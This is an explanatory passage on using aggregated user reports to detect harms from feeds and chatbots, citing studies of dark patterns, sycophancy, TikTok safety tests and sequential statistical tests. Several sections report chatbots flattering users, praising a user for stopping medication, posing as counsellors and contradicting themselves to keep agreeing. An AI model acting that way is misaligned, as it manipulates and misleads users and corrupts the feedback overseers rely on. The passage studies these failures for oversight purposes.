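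| Dark pattern | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Recommending particular brands without being asked | 31 |
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padding an answer to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding where information came from | 15 |

People recognised manipulation most easily when a chatbot broke a rule they already knew from elsewhere, such as the rule that salespeople should not pose as advisers. Padding and flattery are harder to recognise because they resemble thoroughness and politeness. Some participants overlooked them because the answer contained what they needed, and others assumed the AI knew better than they did.

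Participants probably recognized manipulation more easily here than they would in daily life, because they saw a neutral answer next to the manipulative one and had just been asked about manipulation. In one conversation, a chatbot congratulated a user for giving up medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the alternative, which urged the user to talk to a doctor. Outside a study, the participant would have seen only the praise. All 34 participants were under 30, so older users might do better or worse.

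Recognising a dark pattern did not always turn people against it. Some participants knew that a chatbot's high estimate of their IQ was flattery but still preferred it to a cautious answer. Shi and colleagues also found that people disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was to blame. Users who blame their own gullibility are unlikely to report the problem to the company.

Users can also mistake the better chatbot for the worse one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked on problems with two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one less so. The vast majority could not tell the two styles apart. One participant had a mistaken theory about a task and still believed it after the less sycophantic chatbot pointed to the actual problem. The participant gave that chatbot a low rating for reliability. A company that collected this rating would have recorded a false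 alarm about the better chatbot.

When asked about their own experience, however, twelve participants in the same study described chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing with the user. They noticed the sycophancy because it produced two incompatible answers that they could compare.

### Clicks that users would not endorse

Ranking a feed by engagement can favour posts that people would rather not have seen, as with the insult to a user's home town.

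Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

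Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

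An individual user would struggle to notice a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, someone who compared a random political tweet from each set would prefer the newer one to the algorithm's choice about 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, one person would need to rate nearly 500 political tweets from each set. The researchers could detect it because they had ratings from hundreds of people.

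Surveys of overall satisfaction could also miss it. People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better on average, so a company that asked only about the whole feed would have seen a small success.

People's stated preferences may not be the right target. Someone who says they don't want angry politics but reads it every evening may be describing the person they would like to be. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what participants said they wanted. That timeline had less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users might like such a feed even if it narrowed their view of politics, so their satisfaction would not show whether it served the public.

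The study covers only two weeks on a platform that has since changed its ranking several times, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, so its estimates don't apply directly to X today.

### No feed to compare with

P3 did not complain to Facebook in 2015 because she did not know that any posts were missing. A user may likewise not know that a protection is missing.

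In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document. According to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. TikTok ran the test to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people kept using the app.

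One of the users without the protection was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that almost 10% broke its rules. The review confirmed that TikTok had withheld the protection from him "by design", but it can't establish whether the safer feed would have saved his life.

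Users in this group could have complained about individual videos, but not about TikTok withholding a protection, because they didn't know that it existed or that nine in ten users had it. Comparing feeds with a friend would not have helped much, since personalised feeds differ anyway. TikTok could compare two large groups that it had selected at random, which was far more informative.

Withholding a change from a random group is a standard way to find out what it does, and would be easy to defend in a short test of whether the safety features protected people. A year-long test of whether they reduced use of the app is much harder to defend, especially one that included children. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two American senators demanded an explanation from the company. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continued to invest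 significantly in safety.

A lawsuit by the state of New York describes a second experiment, in which users had even more reason to think they were safe. The state claims that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users a fake version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The users believed they had turned the tool on, but their feeds did not change. An employee allegedly objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

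If the allegation is true, anyone in this group who complained that the reset did nothing was right. They would have had trouble convincing others, though, because a friend who tried the button would probably have had the real version, and a reporter or researcher might have too. Others in the group may have blamed themselves for watching the wrong videos after the reset, much as people with Vaccaro's random slider blamed themselves for their feeds.

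### Which faults users are placed to notice

Users are most likely to notice a misaligned optimization when it suddenly produces results they dislike and can judge for themselves. Someone who asks how to sleep better and gets a list of products can object at once, without knowing how the company trained the chatbot. Programmers could tell that Claude Code had become worse because they had seen it do the same kind of work well a few weeks earlier.

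Users are much less likely to notice a problem when a company optimizes for their approval or attention. A user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly and is unlikely to complain unless it becomes absurd, as it did in April 2025. Similarly, a company that measures engagement will take replies to angry posts as evidence that the feed is working. One person also can't detect small effects spread over hundreds of posts, or the absence of a protection they never had. When the harm falls on someone else, such as the other party to a quarrel, the user may not notice anything wrong.

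For the invented updates from earlier, suppose 2% break users' code and 2% make a chatbot mildly more flattering. Complaints surge after 80% of the updates that break code, but after only 20% of those that add flattery, the same rate as after sound updates. If a company sees no surge after a release, the probability that the release broke users' code falls from 2% to about 0.5%, while the probability that it added flattery stays at 2%. If users like the flattery enough that complaints surge only 10% of the time, the lack of a surge slightly raises the probability that the release added flattery, to about 2.2%.

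## How reports can be turned into evidence

A thousand complaints about a feed may mean that it has harmed a thousand people, or that one popular video prompted its viewers to complain. To tell the difference, somebody has to collect the reports, record their context (such as the user's settings and software version) and compare them with the population of users they came from. If a test then shows a pattern, they can look for its cause and act. Users have tried to do much of this themselves, with mixed results.

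### Users who run their own tests

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call that showed him beside a Black colleague. Twitter's preview cropped the wide picture to show only the user, who had lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed only him.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how other users joined in. One put the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the algorithm chose McConnell because of his red tie, so a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other users tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

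Changing one thing at a time was good practice, but a few striking pictures can't show how often an algorithm prefers one group. One user did better by running 92 trials with a standard set of photographs, and found a preference for Black faces. Even 92 trials leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so they could easily miss a 55% preference.

Twitter's own researchers ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined photos of celebrities in random pairs, with 10,000 pairs for each comparison between two groups. The algorithm strongly favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. For example, it chose white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

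The users who suspected a preference for white faces were therefore right about these photos, but their tests made the preference look much stronger than it was. The algorithm always cropped around the point it scored highest, so a tiny difference between two faces' scores could produce the same crop every time anyone posted the picture. Repeating the McConnell test thus added little information about other faces.

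Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped out women's heads and showed their bodies. In January 2019, the preview of a news site's picture of two women and two men cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photos of each sex, chosen because they were likely to show more than a face. In at most three photos of each sex, the algorithm focused on something other than the head, usually a number on a sports shirt or a badge. The sample is too small to rule out a rare problem, but it shows no sign that the algorithm favored women's bodies.

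How easily users can prove a claim depends on what they can compare. Hotel guests who gave the lowest possible marks on Booking.com expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Any guest could check this, because they chose every input and saw the output. From 2011, many business owners suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, but this was harder to test. They could see their own hidden reviews, but they also needed to know whether Yelp hid fewer good reviews for similar businesses that did advertise.

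Publicity is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The Yelp complaints led to many lawsuits and a lot of publicity, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias. The Booking.com users had proof and got little attention, although the site eventually lowered its minimum score to 1. Publicity also affected which 15 user-led audits Shen and colleagues found, because they started from well-known examples, so these cases can't show how often such audits reach the right answer.

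### What Mozilla's reports could not show

Mozilla collected reports more systematically for *YouTube Regrets* (2021), for which 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately let the volunteers decide what "regret" meant. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they reported 3,362 videos, including election conspiracy theories and a sexual parody of *Toy Story*. Research assistants estimated that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's own rules on what the site should host or recommend.

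The main finding was that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That figure alone is weak evidence about the algorithm, because YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time. Recommended videos might have received about 70% of the reports even if they were no worse than others.

Another of Mozilla's figures is more informative. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, after accounting for how many of each they watched. But some of the difference may be because people are quicker to report a video they didn't ask for. The reporting rate was also 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language. YouTube may have recommended worse videos there, or volunteers may have been more willing to report them.

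According to the web version of Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, only 1,662 volunteers filed the reports, about 4% of those who installed the extension. The others may have seen nothing regrettable or forgotten about the extension. Mozilla therefore couldn't estimate how many regrettable videos its volunteers watched, let alone how many other YouTube users watched.

### Comparing reports with users

Reports can still be useful when most harms go unreported, provided that we know something about who reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for finding groups of users that a system harms more often than average. It flags a group if:

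group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

The person running the test chooses the threshold β. With β = 1.75, a group that makes up 20% of users must account for more than 35% of the reports to exceed the threshold.

A group can exceed the threshold because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define two quantities:

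relative risk = P(harm, for someone in the group) / P(harm, for an average user)

report-to-harm ratio = P(report) / P(harm)

The second quantity includes false reports, so it can be greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. It follows that:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × (group's report-to-harm ratio / average report-to-harm ratio)

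If the group's report-to-harm ratio is at most b times the average, then a group above the threshold must have:

relative risk ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the system harms members of the group at least 40% more often than average. These invented figures show a case where the relative risk is exactly 1.4:

| | Users | People harmed | Reports | Reports per harm |
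|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 2,000 | 140 | 35 | 0.25 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 360 | 65 | 0.18 |
| **All users** | **10,000** | **500** | **100** | **0.20** |

The system harms 7% of the group and 5% of all users. The tester sees only the numbers of users and reports, and must assume something about the last column. The tester doesn't need to know that 80% of harms went unreported, as long as the group's ratio isn't too far above the average.

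The formula also depends on choosing the right reference population. Suppose 10% of creators write half of all posts, and a platform wrongly hides one post in a hundred, whoever wrote it. The busy creators will send about half the reports, five times their share of creators. More of their posts are wrongly hidden per person, but the platform treats each post the same way. To test for discrimination, we should compare their share of reports with their share of posts.

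Dai and colleagues give a second formula for estimating how many members of a group the system harms, rather than how the group compares with the average:

share of group harmed ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

T is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group, divided by the reporting rate among all users. F is the same ratio for unharmed members, and the formula requires T to be larger than F. Suppose the reporting rate is 1% among all users, 2% among a group's harmed members and 1% among its unharmed members. T is then 2 and F is 1. If the group exceeds a threshold of β = 1.5, at least 1.5% of its members report. That is halfway between 1% and 2%, so the system must have harmed at least half of the group.

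### How folk theories affect the result

A folk theory can change both how often people report and what they count as harm. Suppose the group in the table believes the platform suppresses people like them, so they check their posts more often and complain when one does badly. Their report-to-harm ratio could then be twice the average. If it is, b is 2, and the lower bound on their relative risk falls to 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. The same 35 reports would no longer show that the platform harms them more than average.

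They don't show that the group is wrong, either. With a lower bound of 0.875, the relative risk could be 1 or 1.75. The belief could explain the extra reports, but finding out whether it does requires other evidence, such as an audit of posts from both groups.

In the second formula, a belief in suppression matters most if it produces false reports. If unharmed members of the group report at 1.5 times the average rate instead of the average rate, F rises to 1.5 and the lower bound on the share harmed falls from a half to zero.

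Folk theories can also hide harm. Users of the random popularity slider often blamed themselves. If members of a group do the same, and this makes them half as likely as average to report each harm, the system could harm them twice as often as average and they would still send no more than their share of reports.

Reports alone aren't enough to estimate b. A platform could estimate it by checking a random sample of accounts for wrongly applied restrictions, then counting how many of the affected users had complained. The sample must include users who did not complain.

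### Testing as reports arrive

Someone who waits a year to analyse the reports may find a serious harm too late, but testing after every report makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary significance test might have a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once. If analysts repeat it after each new report and the reports keep coming, chance alone will eventually produce a "significant" result.

Dai and colleagues solve this with tests designed for repeated checking. The one they favour works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from a particular group. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by:

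1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of users)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. For a group with 20% of users and β = 1.75, a bet with λ = 1 multiplies the money by 1.65 after a report from the group and by 0.65 after any other report. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 35%, the bet is fair:

0.35 × 1.65 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 1

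If the true share is lower, the gambler loses money on average. Someone making fair or losing bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. Reaching $100 is therefore strong evidence that the group's share is above 35%, however often anyone checked. The actual test adjusts λ after each report, based on the reports so far.

Testing many groups requires a higher target, because each group adds another chance of a false alarm. For 29 groups and a 10% overall chance of wrongly flagging any of them, the target is 29 / 0.1 = $290. If a group's true share of reports were 60%, the gambler in the example would typically need about 45 reports to reach $290.

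Dai and colleagues tried the test on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, an American government database of possible vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that the risk was highest in young men.

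The researchers knew the answer before they began and looked only at reports that mentioned myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis from among many possible conditions, although doctors had already published cases. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from health professionals and manufacturers, while reports about a feed would come mostly from its users.

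Their second example was harder, because many of the reports were misleading. They took American mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated reports from people whose applications had failed. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about who reports. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average, and the true relative risk of the first group it flagged.

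| Who reports | Reports needed (β = 1.2) | Relative risk | Reports needed (β = 1.8) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a much higher risk under all three assumptions, even when most of the people reporting had not suffered the harm. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which is valid with this kind of test.

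The results were better than the formula guarantees. When everyone who was refused a loan reported it, one group's report-to-harm ratio was 2.3 times the average. With b = 2.3 and β = 1.8, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 0.78, but the groups flagged first averaged 1.89. A different test went wrong when people with high debts reported most. With β = 1.6, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, hardly above normal.

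### Harm that affects everyone

All of these tests compare groups with one another. If an update makes a chatbot more flattering to everyone by the same amount, each group still sends its usual share of the reports, and the tests don't detect the change even if the total number of reports has risen tenfold.

One solution may be to treat the users of each software version as a group. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, but did not test the idea on software versions. Suppose a company gives an update to a random 10% of users, who then send 25% of the reports, or 2.5 times their share. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report each harm, the update has at least doubled their risk of harm relative to the average.

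That comparison works best early. Once more than 57% of users have the update, their share of reports can't exceed 1.75 times their share of users, even if they file every report. The update should also go to a random group without an announcement, because people who install a new version eagerly, or know that they have one, may look harder for faults.

Reports can also be grouped by other details. In the earlier invented example of a coding tool, a bug raised the failure rate from 20% to 50% in the 10% of sessions that had been idle for an hour. If people report each failure equally often, idle sessions will produce about 22% of the reports, more than twice their share of use. A form that records how long the session was idle makes the bug much easier to find.

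Without this kind of design, public app reviews are much weaker evidence. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, a chatbot app for companionship and role-play, to the app version current when each review appeared. Average ratings rose and fell between versions, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Unhappy users complained about content filters, login problems and worse conversations, and a common phrase was "bring back old C.AI".

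A company can use these reviews to decide which releases to investigate, but not to establish whether a release caused a drop in ratings. Munira and Manikonda singled out versions whose average rating changed by more than 0.3 stars, which was about the typical change from one version to the next. If two versions have only 50 reviews each, chance could easily produce a difference that large. A company can also change the model on its servers without updating the app, and reviewers may be reacting to a price rise or a news story.

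Researchers can also compare what users write now with what they wrote before. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written from December 2022 to November 2025. They trained a model to identify recurring topics and measured how common each was over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

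The researchers then tested whether anyone could have noticed this at the time. They again used a sequential test, but compared a topic's frequency with its past frequency instead of comparing groups of users. The test would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, about five months before the wave of admiring emails to OpenAI's leaders.

This result is promising because many of these people weren't complaining. About 20% of the posts about therapy alone also told a personal story of benefiting from ChatGPT. A system that counted only complaints would have missed them. An alert about the topic would have given OpenAI a reason to study these users, but it wouldn't have been evidence of harm, and some of them may have been getting real help.

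Dai and colleagues also chose to track therapy when they already knew it would matter. A test that relied on topics from the forum's first 16 weeks never raised an alert, because it identified posts about therapy too poorly. Reddit users are also a skewed sample, and they post what seems worth posting. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30% of the complaints about it involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses made up about 2% of messages in an earlier OpenAI study. People who feel they have lost a friend are far more likely to post than people whose spreadsheet formula no longer works, so we can't use the gap to estimate how many users were upset.

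### Coordinated reports

The calculations so far assume that people decide independently whether to report, and a small campaign can break that assumption. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and sends 20 of 100 genuine reports. If supporters add 24 more in its name, the group's share rises to 44 of 124, or just over 35%, which exceeds a threshold of β = 1.75. Triggering the betting test would take more reports, but a persistent campaign could supply them.

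Opponents can also hide a real harm by sending extra reports. If a group has sent 35 of 100 reports, 75 more from people outside the group reduce its share to 20%, the share we would expect if nothing were wrong.

Coordination doesn't prove that reports are false. The Yelp business owners discussed their suspicions in a forum and had money at stake, but the same would be true of people with a real grievance. Discarding every report that resembles another could remove the best evidence of a widespread fault.

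A better response is to check a random sample of the reports. Suppose investigators can confirm 40% of the sampled reports from the group in the first table and 80% of the others. The group's 35 reports then represent about 14 confirmed harms, and the other 65 represent about 52. The group's share of confirmed harms is 14 of 66, or 21%, so its apparent excess almost disappears. Checking a sample corrects for false reports, but not for a campaign that persuades people to report real harms they would otherwise have ignored.

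To correct for that as well, a company could ask a random sample of users whether anything had gone wrong. Campaigners can't choose to be in the sample, and the sample would include people who would never file a report. Such a survey would find few cases of a rare harm, though, so it can only supplement an open reporting system.

Publishing the results as they come in creates a similar difficulty. People may be more willing to report a problem if they see that others have had it, but their reports are then no longer independent. One compromise is to publish the totals but analyse reports made before and after publication separately.

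### Who collects the reports

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose permanent reporting systems for AI products. People affected by a product would describe specific experiences, and an administrator would combine the reports over time and act if they showed a certain pattern. The reporters need not be users. A chatbot user's friends and relatives could report on its effects, which might reveal some harms the user doesn't recognise.

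The researchers distinguish this from existing databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories about many different systems and so can't show how often one chatbot fails. They also contrast two American government databases. The consumer finance database passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together. Staff at VAERS, the vaccine safety database, look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

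Choosing who runs a reporting system involves a trade-off. The company that runs a product knows how many people use each version and can reverse an update within hours, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool can collect doctors' reports and press the supplier for changes. A charity or regulator can apply public or legal pressure, but may not know how many people use the product. Outside projects tend to depend on grants, and some have closed.

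Legal channels could help collect reports. Dai and colleagues noted in 2025 that Articles 85 and 87 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 cover individual reports of harm. They describe such policies as high level and try to fill in the practical details, such as what a report should contain and what result should lead to action. To use the method above, a regulator also needs to know how many users are in each group or on each version.

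### From a pattern to a remedy

A test that flags a group shows where to look for a cause. When Twitter's researchers had the algorithm score each photo separately rather than in joined pairs, its preference for white men over Black men reversed, while its preference for women over men remained. The surrounding picture evidently affected the scores. Yee and colleagues suggest that light skin stood out because most of the photos had dark backgrounds. That would also explain why the user who ran 92 trials on a plain white background found a preference for Black faces.

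They call this explanation speculative, but Twitter didn't need to confirm it before acting. After the complaints in 2020, the company said it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control. Yee and colleagues went further and recommended that Twitter stop using the algorithm to choose crops. They argued that a statistical test can't capture everything wrong with a demeaning crop, which may hurt the person in the picture even if it happens equally often to everyone. Letting people choose how their pictures appear addresses that complaint whether or not the algorithm is biased.
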